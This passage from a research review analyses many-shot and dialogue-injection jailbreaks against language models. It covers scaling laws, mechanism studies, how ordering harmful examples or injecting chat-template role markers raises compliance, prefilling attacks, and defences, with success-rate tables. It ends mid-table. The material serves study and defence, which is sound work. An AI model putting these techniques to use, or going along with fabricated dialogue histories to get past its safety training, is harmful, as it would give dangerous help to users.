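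Anthropic found similar power laws on harmless tasks. As researchers added examples, the base model behind Claude 2.0 gave higher probabilities to the correct answers on six sets of questions about logic, trivia and common sense. This fits the idea that the jailbreak relies on ordinary in-context learning. If it does, blocking the jailbreak could also make legitimate few-shot prompting less useful. But similar curves are only indirect evidence of a shared cause, since different processes can produce approximate power laws over a limited range.

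### The HarmBench replication

Most of these results depend on models, data and code that outsiders cannot access. As a partial check, a separate group within the team repeated the attack on HarmBench, the public benchmark that Wei and colleagues also used. The group wrote its own code and tested Claude 2.0 on 200 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31 percent of requests. The best result HarmBench had published for Claude 2.0 was 2 percent, from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The two figures come from different judges, but this probably does not explain the gap. In 77 percent of the cases where GPT-4 and HarmBench's judge disagreed, HarmBench's judge had labeled the answer harmful, so the published figure probably comes from the judge that counts more answers as successes.

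Choosing examples from the same category as the request helped, especially in short prompts. Adding other attacks to the examples raised the success rate to around 40 percent. In its main experiments, Anthropic also got more harmful answers at every prompt length when it combined many-shot prompts with wording that sets a model's helpfulness against its safety training. Strings from GCG, the automated search attack, helped a great deal when the prompt had no examples but much less in longer prompts. The researchers suspect the strings' effect depends on their position in the text, which shifts with each added example.

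The replication makes it less likely that a coding error or an unusual set of questions explains the main findings. It is not fully independent, because the same team ran it on the same target model. The team also took its example answers from HarmBench's published results on the same 200 requests, so some examples may have closely resembled the request being tested, which could have inflated the success rates. The paper also notes that the categories with the lowest success rates had the fewest examples in the prompts, which could have biased the results downward.

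### Tests on later models

Ackerman and Panickssery also found the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 100 target answers for each dataset, and the harmful answers became steadily more likely as they added examples two at a time, up to 48. Attacks with four examples mostly failed, but with 48 the model often gave inappropriate answers. This extends the law to a newer model from another developer, but over a much smaller range of example counts than in the original study. Panickssery was also an author of the original paper.

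*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger departure. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 requests that models had refused without examples. They repeated each test five times with the examples in a new order. Success reached an early peak at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

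The full pattern appeared only when the prompt also began with a malicious instruction. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the final rise. Kim and colleagues used one of the malicious instructions in most of their further experiments, so the early peak may be due as much to that instruction as to the examples.

They also separated the number of examples from prompt length, which rise together in most studies. They filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long exchanges, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Success followed prompt length much more closely than the number of exchanges. Random filler text also worked on some models, which is hard to explain if the models are only copying a pattern of compliance.

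If length is what matters, the power law could still have the same form. When every example has $L$ tokens, a prompt with $n$ examples has $T = nL$ tokens, and

$$Cn^{-\alpha} = (CL^{\alpha})\,T^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent is the same whether a researcher counts examples or tokens. But if compliance depends on the number of tokens, an attacker could not make up for a small context window by using shorter examples.

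Kim and colleagues' other results are harder to reconcile with the original study. Examples on many topics had no consistent advantage over examples on one topic. The researchers suggest this may be because their examples came from public datasets, which the models may have seen before, while Anthropic generated new ones. The rise and fall in success shows that the power law can't safely predict success rates for these models, since a forecast based on the early rise would have missed the later decline. It doesn't directly contradict the law, because the researchers measured success rates and not the probability of fixed answers.

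The most recent test, Dai and Patel's *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), covers four open models, including two with about 30 billion parameters. Dai and Patel placed between 4 and 128 examples in the conversation history, varied how many were harmful, and measured compliance with 1,404 harmful requests, each tested with two random sets of examples. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the harmful share increased. A longer prompt is unlikely to explain this increase, because Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed in each comparison and limited the length of each example.

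The fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, rarely complied, even with 128 harmful examples. The share of harmful examples had a small but statistically detectable effect in the longest prompts. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model specifically to resist many-shot attacks, though they had no direct evidence of this. Gpt-oss-20b is larger than Llama-3.1-8B, which was much more vulnerable, so size alone does not determine how well a model resists. Because Dai and Patel measured compliance and did not fit a power law, their results cannot establish whether gpt-oss-20b has a lower exponent or only a higher intercept that 128 examples were too few to overcome.

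## What the model takes from the examples

Fabricated exchanges could influence a model in several ways. They portray an assistant that helps with dangerous requests, so the model may continue in that character. They contain earlier answers, which the model may copy or adapt. They also repeat a format in which an answer follows every question, and the model may continue it. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, often on harmless tasks. The differences affect which examples are dangerous and what safety training would have to change.

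### Inferring the kind of assistant

Most documents stay consistent from beginning to end, so a model that identifies the kind of text early, such as a recipe, will predict the rest better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning arises from this consistency. In their account, the model infers a hidden property, or "latent concept", that the examples in a prompt share. They trained small models on artificial documents, and the models did learn from examples in their prompts.

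In a demonstration jailbreak, the hidden property would be the kind of assistant that is speaking. Wei and colleagues' formula for few-shot attacks, with one harmful and one safe source of text, is a simple version of this idea. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar split to prove a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They assume that the ill-behaved part of the model contributes some share of its output, however small, and that this part is distinguishable from the rest. This means that each new sentence from the ill-behaved part is, on average, more probable under that part than under the rest by at least a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. With a further assumption, they show that a long enough attack can overcome a protective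 instruction at the start of the prompt.

The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it would fit in a real context window or that a list of fabricated exchanges is such a prompt.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, made more specific predictions. They used sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and gave models up to 128 examples with answers that fit the persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. In their account, steering changes the model's starting belief about which persona is speaking, and examples add evidence. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, then

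$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ is the log-odds with no examples or steering. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to the data. When $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

The persona becomes more likely than not once the right side passes zero, which happens at

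$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b+am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

With the invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, an unsteered model reaches this point after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. A small change inside the model can therefore greatly change how many examples an attacker needs.

The formula's predictions of how steering shifts the curve closely matched the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a correlation of 0.98 for the answers and 0.97 for the tipping points. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit but not on longer prompts, so the results don't show that a short test can forecast the effect of hundreds of examples.

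The close fit also only partly supports the Bayesian explanation. Bayes' theorem does not by itself make later examples count for less. The researchers added the discount $\delta$ because earlier work had found a power law. The prediction that steering and examples add in the log-odds is more distinctive, but any process that sums influences before turning them into a probability would behave the same way. The main tests also covered only yes-or-no persona questions, which do not require the model to write a dangerous answer.

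*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three alternatives, including the two power laws from Anthropic's study. On small models trained on artificial data, all four formulas fit the full learning curves about equally well, with typical errors between 2.7 and 2.8 percent of the average probability. When fit to only the first 5 percent of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest best, with an error of 4.9 percent compared with 6.2 percent for the ordinary power law. After fine-tuning, however, it fit slightly worse than the others. The shape of a learning curve therefore gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

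The Bayesian formula usefully separates a behaviour's starting probability from how easily examples bring it out. Arora and colleagues used it to compare the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but the model could learn it from examples just as readily. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that fine-tuning raised the intercept of the power law but left the exponent largely unchanged.

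### Copying earlier answers

A second explanation concerns attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its input. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ms Alvarez" and later "Ms" again, an induction head attends to "Alvarez" and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for similar heads that copy false answers. They gave models up to 40 examples of classification tasks, such as labeling sentences positive or negative, with the labels consistently swapped. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 swapped examples than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly picked the specific wrong label used in the swap, which shows that it was following the pattern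 in the examples and was not merely confused.

The researchers then worked out what answer the model would give if it stopped partway through its layers. Correct and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged after about layer 13, and accuracy with false examples then fell. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples from 37 to 48 percent and lowered accuracy with correct examples by about one percentage point.

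A few attention heads accounted for much of the effect. Halawi and colleagues used a toy task to find five heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing these heads, about 1 percent of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by an average of 39 percent across 14 other datasets. Removing five random heads made little difference. When only half the labels were swapped, removing the same five heads reduced the gap by about 15 percent.

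This is stronger causal evidence than a well-fitting curve, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. But the evidence concerns one-word labels. A fabricated exchange about one crime usually does not contain the answer to a question about another, so literal copying cannot explain a successful jailbreak. The heads would have to carry over something more abstract, such as "answer this kind of request".

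Attention heads can carry a rule over from examples in arithmetic prompts. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every example sum was one too high. The model first did ordinary addition and then added one, and specific heads carried over the second step from the examples. The study also identified two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples. Adding one is far simpler than complying with a dangerous request, so these findings may not apply to jailbreaks.

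Copying and inference are also compatible, since attention heads could be how a model carries out something close to Bayesian inference. But attention heads cannot be the only possible mechanism for in-context learning, because Xie and colleagues also observed it in LSTMs, an older type of neural network without attention heads.

### Continuing the format

The content of the example answers may matter less than it seems. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random choices from the same set of labels generally lowered performance by no more than 5 percentage points. The models still benefited from examples that no longer showed which answer went with which question.

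Other changes lowered performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Replacing the questions with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Examples that didn't pair questions with answers were generally no better than no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of input and the format.

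Differences in set-up may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large effect of false labels in GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues swapped labels consistently and used more examples, which gave the model a clear false rule to learn. In Min and colleagues' work, GPT-J also lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. How much the answers matter seems to depend on the model and on whether the errors form a pattern.

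If demonstration jailbreaks worked only through format, examples of an assistant answering harmless questions should work as well as harmful ones. A few examples should also be enough, since Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight. But Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers steadily more often as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. Safety training could explain the difference, however, because no task in the earlier work required a model to overcome a tendency to refuse.

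### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel tested the effect of content directly by mixing two kinds of examples in the context. In the $N_h$ harmful compliance examples, an assistant answers a dangerous request, while in the $N_b$ harmless ones, it answers an ordinary request. Both kinds show an assistant doing what the user asked. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What compliance depends on | Effect of adding harmless examples |
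|---|---|---|
| Total-count | $N_b + N_h$ | Same as adding harmful examples |
| Harmful-count | $N_h$ alone | None |
| Joint-count | $N_b$ and $N_h$ separately | More compliance (amplification) or less (dilution) |

The harmful examples came from 1,492 requests in a public collection, with answers written by a version of gpt-oss-20b modified not to refuse. The researchers placed the main set of harmless examples, taken from general conversations, before the harmful ones. The 1,404 harmful queries came from three separate benchmarks, and a model called WildGuard labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance.

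Without examples, gpt-oss-20b complied with 10 percent of the queries, OLMo-3.1-32B with 16 percent, Gemma-4-31B with 22 percent and Llama-3.1-8B with 34 percent.

The total-count hypothesis predicts that compliance will stay level if the total number of examples is fixed. Compliance instead rose with the share of harmful examples on Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. The results were similar when the harmless examples were questions that only sounded risky, or harmless rewrites that kept the structure of the harmful requests. Neither format nor subject matter can easily explain this pattern, so the model must be picking up something about the harmfulness of the requests that the assistant answers in the examples.

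The result for gpt-oss-20b is less clear. The researchers rejected the total-count hypothesis in the main test, but did not reject it at any total when they used the harmless rewrites. The model's compliance stayed low whatever the examples, so its results are weak evidence about which examples mattered.

### The effect of harmless examples

To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fit a logistic regression to the results:

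$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of compliance. A $\beta_2$ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis. A positive value means harmless examples amplify the attack, and a negative value means they dilute it.

For Gemma-4-31B, $\beta_2$ was −0.201. Suppose that Gemma complies with half of the harmful queries after a certain number of harmful examples, and a researcher adds 31 harmless ones. The term $\log(N_b+1)$ rises from $\log 1$, which is 0, to $\log 32$, which is about 3.47 in natural logarithms. The log-odds therefore change by

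$$-0.201 \times 3.47 \approx -0.70$$

and the odds shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.70}$, or about 0.50. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 2, and compliance falls from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for all four models.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by | Compliance, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | 35% |
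| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.96 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.032 | 1.12 | 53% |

The OLMo coefficient is not significantly different from zero, which is consistent with the harmful-count hypothesis. The gpt-oss-20b coefficient is statistically significant but tiny. If compliance started at 10 percent, a more realistic rate for this model, 31 harmless examples would raise it only to about 11 percent.

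Because the formula uses logarithms, the first harmless example reduces Gemma's odds by 13 percent, but after 31 examples it takes 32 more to reduce them by another 13 percent. Dai and Patel chose this form in advance and did not test it against alternatives, so the calculation only summarizes the trend.

Adding harmless examples can dilute the harmful ones enough to reverse the attack. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama's compliance rate was about 10 percentage points lower than with no examples. Prompt length cannot explain the drop, because the added examples made the prompt longer. Kim and colleagues found that attack success on similar models followed prompt length more closely than the number of examples, but their result evidently does not extend to mixed content. The distance between the harmful examples and the query does not explain the drop either, because those examples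 stayed next to the query.

Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges bring out a "helpful and harmless" persona in Gemma and Llama. This fits the Bayesian explanation, since a harmless exchange could be evidence for a safe assistant. But the explanation could fit the other models equally well. If a harmless exchange is just as typical of harmful assistants as of safe ones, it should have no effect, as in OLMo. If a model treats it as evidence of an assistant that always complies, it should amplify the attack. The explanation can describe each result afterwards, but it did not predict which models would show which effect.

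Copying by attention heads could also produce dilution. Harmless examples might draw attention away from the harmful ones, much as correct labels compete with false ones in a classification prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence against format as the main explanation, but it does not distinguish between inference and copying.

### Where training changes the effect

The developers of OLMo released versions from successive stages of training, which let Dai and Patel see when harmless examples stopped raising compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would raise a 50 percent compliance rate to about 58 percent. The coefficient was −0.011 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and −0.012 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and neither value differed significantly from zero.

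The first version of the model seems to have linked safety with general cooperativeness, so examples of ordinary helpfulness also made it more willing to answer harmful queries. DPO may have taught it that helping with one request does not mean helping with the next. The final stage reduced overall compliance further but left the effect of harmless examples at about zero.

The timing points to preference training but does not show which part of it was responsible, because DPO changed both the training method and the data. The comparison also covers only one family of models. Dai and Patel measured only behaviour, so they leave open whether the model's internal representation of compliance changed.

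### Order and copied phrases

Dai and Patel also arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in five different orders. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when all the harmful examples came immediately before the query, and next most when the order was alternating or random. They complied least when the harmful examples were at the beginning or in the middle, with nearly identical results for the two positions. Compliance differed between the most and least effective orders by 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Order made almost no difference for gpt-oss-20b.

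In some cases, the position of the harmful examples mattered more when there were fewer of them. Gemma complied with 51 percent of queries when 16 harmful examples followed 48 harmless ones, but with 22 to 32 percent in the other orders. When most of the examples were harmful, alternating them with harmless ones led to slightly higher compliance from Gemma than putting all the harmful ones at the end.

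The recency effect is a problem for the simplest Bayesian explanation. In the formula from Wei and colleagues, each example multiplies the weight of the evidence by a factor, so the order of the examples makes no difference. The explanation can still hold if the model allows for the speaker changing partway through a conversation, because recent examples would then be a better guide to the current speaker. Xie and colleagues also found that order mattered in their artificial setting. Attention heads that favour nearby text would produce the same pattern, so the recency effect again fits both explanations.

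Dai and Patel also tested whether models copy wording and compliance together. They began every example answer with the same phrase, either a neutral label or a cheerful offer to help, and checked whether the model's answer to the harmful query began the same way. Llama often copied the phrase even when it refused. When the examples used the neutral label, 87 percent of its refusals began with it, and when they used the offer to help, 52 percent did. Gemma included the offer in 52 percent of its compliant answers but only 0.1 percent of its refusals.

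In the mix with 16 harmful examples, Llama copied the neutral label most of the time, but its compliance fell below its level with no examples. Gemma's compliance rose sharply, but it rarely copied the label. These differences are some of the clearest evidence that format imitation and harmful compliance are separate effects.

However, they are not completely independent. The cheerful phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points on Llama and OLMo, and lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious. They also describe Gemma's refusal as an override that discards other signals from the context. Gemma may instead have learned a fixed way to open a refusal during training, which would leave no room for a copied phrase.

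All these results depend on a judge that checks only for refusals, so a change in compliance may not mean an equal change in how much dangerous information the models give. All four models have open weights and at most about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. The training-stage result needs to be repeated on other models because only OLMo had intermediate versions available.

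### Attention in long prompts

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, looked inside a safety-trained model during a many-shot attack. They divided a prompt with 32 harmful examples into segments, one per example, and measured how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distributed its attention. For each segment $i$, they calculated

$$R_i = 1 - S_{i,i}$$

where $S_{i,i}$ is the share of attention that the segment's tokens give to their own segment. $R_i$ is therefore the share that goes to earlier ones. The researchers averaged it over all the model's layers and attention heads. It rose as the prompt went on and levelled off at around 24 examples.

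Ma and colleagues suggest that the rise in $R_i$ reflects a growing focus on the pattern of compliance, but $R_i$ would rise even if attention did not depend on content. If attention were spread evenly over all available text in examples of equal length, about 69 percent of the second example's attention would go to the first, and about 98 percent of the 24th example's attention would go to those before it. This share would rise and then level off simply because later examples have more text before them.

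Attention also matches attack success only loosely. On AdvBench, the success rate against Llama rose from 3 percent with eight examples to 32 percent with 32 and 45 percent with 64, long after attention had levelled off. It then fell to 42 percent with 128. An attack counted as successful if any of three attempts at a request worked. Ma and colleagues suggest that the rate may peak because models of this size make poor use of very long prompts, or because developers trained them against attacks of a particular length.

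In another model, GLM-4-9B, the success rate on AdvBench instead rose from about 1 percent without examples to 34 percent with eight, then stayed near that level up to 128. This early plateau is closer to what Min and colleagues saw on ordinary tasks and is more consistent with an effect of the examples' format. Their content might still matter, because the experiment did not compare harmful examples with harmless ones.

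The same study also shows a weakness of counting refusals. With 128 examples, Qwen-2.5-7B avoided the usual refusal phrases on 35 percent of AdvBench requests, but a judging model found harmful content on only 11 percent. Many of the other replies without refusal phrases were harmless text loosely related to the request. WildGuard is more sophisticated than a phrase search, but it too would probably not label such replies as refusals.

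### Missing experiments

The attention averages cannot show whether induction heads cause demonstration jailbreaks, because they combine heads that may do different things. A more direct test would switch off selected heads, as Halawi and colleagues did, but in a safety-trained model during an attack. If harmful compliance fell while ordinary few-shot learning stayed intact, the copying explanation would have causal support. None of these studies reports that test on harmful requests.

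The Bayesian explanation needs to be tested on predictions made in advance. Researchers could measure how strongly a single harmless or harmful example shifts a model towards compliance, then predict the results for new mixtures and orders of examples before running them. Bigelow and colleagues came closest with their tipping points, but their examples always pointed towards the same persona. Dai and Patel varied the mixture but fit their regression after collecting the results. Combining the two methods would show whether the explanation can predict the differences between models such as Gemma and OLMo.

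## Dialogue injection through a web interface

A person using an ordinary chat page can type a new message but cannot edit the assistant's earlier replies. Anthropic said in 2024 that its standard many-shot attack needed API access because products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a false dialogue history. If users cannot get around this restriction, demonstration attacks are mainly available to people who use an API or run their own model; otherwise, anyone with a browser could try one.

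In March 2025, Meng and colleagues proposed the Dialogue Injection Attack as a way around the barrier. It could work under certain conditions, but their main tests used programming interfaces, where the barrier doesn't exist.

### One message, several turns

Meng and colleagues took the idea from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types in a search box unchanged into a database command, the visitor can type punctuation that ends the search term early and then add their own command. Nothing in the combined text marks which part the site wrote, so the database runs both commands.

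A chat service inserts a user's message into the model's chat template, where it should stay between the markers that open and close the user's turn. If the message contains role markers and the service passes them on as real ones, the user's turn ends early. The model then reads an assistant turn and another user turn, although the person sent only one message. An attacker could use this to add any number of fabricated exchanges.

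The usual remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the typed text to the database separately. A chat model has no separate channel for typed text because it reads the whole conversation as one sequence, so the service has to neutralise typed markers before they reach the model.

### When it could work

The attacker first needs to know or guess the template. Templates for open-weight models are public, but those for closed models often are not. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied a related group of attacks and concluded that these attacks do not apply to chatbots backed by proprietary models, because an attacker does not know which markers to type. By that reasoning, websites that host open-weight models are the most exposed.

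A service might not disclose which open model it uses. Meng and colleagues argue that it probably keeps the model's original template, because changing the template harms the model. To test this, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 10,000 conversations in Llama 3's template. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, fell from 41.2 to 28.8. They report no comparison run with Gemma's own template, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the drop.

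They also developed a test that identifies which of two known templates a model uses, based on how the model repeats earlier text. On three open models, the test was right at least about 90 percent of the time, using at most ten queries. It cannot identify a private template, and choosing among more candidates would take more queries. The test is also the paper's most direct evidence that injection works, because it succeeds only if the model treats typed markers as real.

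The injection also works only if the service fails to neutralise those markers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's API rejected many messages containing reserved markers. Zhu and colleagues found that removing such markers protects hosted models less than defenders had expected.

Message length is also a limit. Meng and colleagues reported that chat pages accepted messages ranging from 2,000 tokens for ChatGPT to 100,000 for Claude. Anthropic's many-shot prompts contained up to 256 examples and almost 70,000 tokens, or roughly 270 tokens per example. A 2,000-token message would hold only about seven examples of that length, and Anthropic's attack failed completely with five.

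### Users need not follow the template

The Dialogue Injection Attack builds on an observation that Jiang, Xu and colleagues made in *ChatBug* (June 2024): developers train a model to follow a chat template, but nothing makes the user follow it. They tested two ways of breaking the format. One left out or replaced the markers around a harmful request, and the other wrote the start of the assistant's answer, which is the same as prefilling.

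The researchers tested eight models on all 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled harmful. A dash means that the model's API did not allow the test.

| Model | Direct request | Markers removed | Answer begun with a fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
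| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | – | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | – | 24.2% |

The exact wording mattered a great deal for some models. When the researchers began the answer with a phrase written for each request, the rate rose from 8.5 to 83.1 percent for Claude 2.1 but fell from 24.2 to 11.0 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

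On Mistral and the two Llama models, removing the markers was much more effective than replacing them with another developer's. With OpenAI's template, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of requests. It apparently still processed the input as a conversation and refused as usual. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the other two models tested both ways, replacing the markers worked about as well as removing them. The harmful-answer rate was 37.9 percent for Vicuna with OpenAI's template and 77.7 percent for GPT-3.5 with Vicuna's template. Safety training can therefore carry over to an unfamiliar format, but not in every model.

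Jiang and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 through a Microsoft Azure service that let customers write the whole prompt, including the template. They attacked Claude through its prefilling feature. None of these tests used a chat page, and OpenAI's own API allowed neither attack.

Zhu and colleagues later repeated both ChatBug attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Phi-4, using 440 requests from the SorryBench benchmark. On average, beginning the answer succeeded 29.0 percent of the time and altering the format 25.6 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for direct requests, so neither attack had any real advantage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer models had more training on their own formats, so altered markers confused them less.

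They also explain why the forged answer failed. A service adds its own markers around whatever the user types, including one that opens a new assistant turn, so an answer the attacker has begun in the message is cut off and the model starts a new one. This should affect fabricated exchanges less, because they end with an ordinary question, which a new assistant turn would normally follow.

### Countermeasures to ChatBug

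Jiang and colleagues tested three defences on Vicuna, the model with the highest average attack success. The first was a reminder to behave responsibly, placed before and after the request. The second, SafeDecoding, uses a safety-trained copy of the model to make unsafe words less likely while the model writes. For the third, adversarial training, they fine-tuned the model to refuse requests that used the two attacks.

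They also used MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, to measure how useful the model remained. The other figures are again the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 2 rated harmful. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Defence | Markers removed | Fixed opening | Opening written for the request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Reminder | 16.3% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 6.07 |
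| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 90.0% | 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 2.6% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.02 |

Only adversarial training worked well against both attacks. The researchers trained on 60 percent of the AdvBench requests and tested on the other 40 percent. Since AdvBench contains many near-repeats, some test requests probably resembled the training ones. The test also used the same kinds of attacks as the training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new way of breaking the template.

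Adversarial training lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a significant drawback. The other two defences lowered the score by similar amounts and gave much less protection, so adversarial training still compares well with them.

Further tests make it unclear how much the training reduces the model's usefulness. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, a version trained for five epochs scored 6.36, slightly above the original model, and gave harmful answers to 17.3 percent of requests with the fixed opening. A version trained on the same mixture for 20 epochs scored only 5.26, and its harmful rate was 50.6 percent. Longer training thus made the model less useful and less safe, whereas in the main test it had made the model safer. The results seem to depend heavily on the training settings, and Jiang and colleagues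 left the study of those settings for future work.

### What the Dialogue Injection Attack paper measured

Meng and colleagues explain how injection could bring three existing attacks to a chat page: prefilling, replacing the system text and adding harmful demonstrations. They describe how to construct the demonstration attack but give no success rate for it in the main text or appendices.

They measured two other attacks that use false histories. In DIA-I, the assistant appears to have already started answering the harmful request, and the user asks it to continue. In DIA-II, the model must first complete a small language task, so the harmful answer comes later in its reply. Neither attack relies on examples of an assistant answering other harmful requests. The demonstration in DIA-II shows the model how to do the language task on a harmless request.

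The paper's best-known results are success rates of 89 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and 82 percent on GPT-4o, measured on AdvBench with up to ten queries. The researchers ran the open models with Ollama, a program for hosting models locally, and reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. That API lets callers write earlier assistant turns directly, so the GPT-4o result is not evidence that injection works on the ChatGPT page.

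Success with a single query varied widely between models. The table shows the AdvBench results as judged by two versions of Llama Guard.

| Model | DIA-I, Llama Guard 2 | DIA-I, Llama Guard 3 | DIA-II, Llama Guard 2 | DIA-II, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5% | 4.4% | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 62.3% | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
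| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 29.0% | 73.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 98.3% | 28.7% | 41.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.7% | 96.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 46.7% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4% | 7.9% | 27.9% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 73.9% |

DIA-I almost always worked on Gemma-2-9B and almost never on Llama-3.1-8B, while DIA-II did much better on the Llama model. A model that resists one kind of false history may therefore still be vulnerable to another. Meng and colleagues suspect that developers had already trained some models against prefilling, which would explain why DIA-I worked on Llama-3-8B but not on Llama-3.1-8B.

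The choice of judge also had a large effect on the measured success rates. GPT-4o's rate for DIA-II differed by 21 percentage points between the two versions of Llama Guard. Both versions classify answers as safe or unsafe and do not check whether the information is correct, so the rates may overstate success under Meng and colleagues' stricter definition.

Repeated queries helped less than the single-query success rate might suggest. Against Llama-3.1-8B, DIA-II succeeded on 65.4 percent of requests with one attempt and 89 percent within ten. If every attempt had an independent 65.4 percent chance of success, the rate after ten attempts would be close to 100 percent. Some requests evidently failed every time, even though the researchers had another model reword the request after each failure. Without rewording, success rose more slowly.

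### Which parts of the false history mattered

The false histories in both attacks had three supporting parts: replacement system text, earlier exchanges in which the assistant agreed never to refuse, and criticism of a forged answer followed by a request to try again. Meng and colleagues removed each part in turn and repeated the single-query test, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| Version | DIA-I, Llama-3-8B | DIA-I, Gemma-2-9B | DIA-II, Llama-2-7B | DIA-II, Llama-3-8B |
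|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 57.1% | 90.6% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| No replacement system text | 1.0% | 86.9% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
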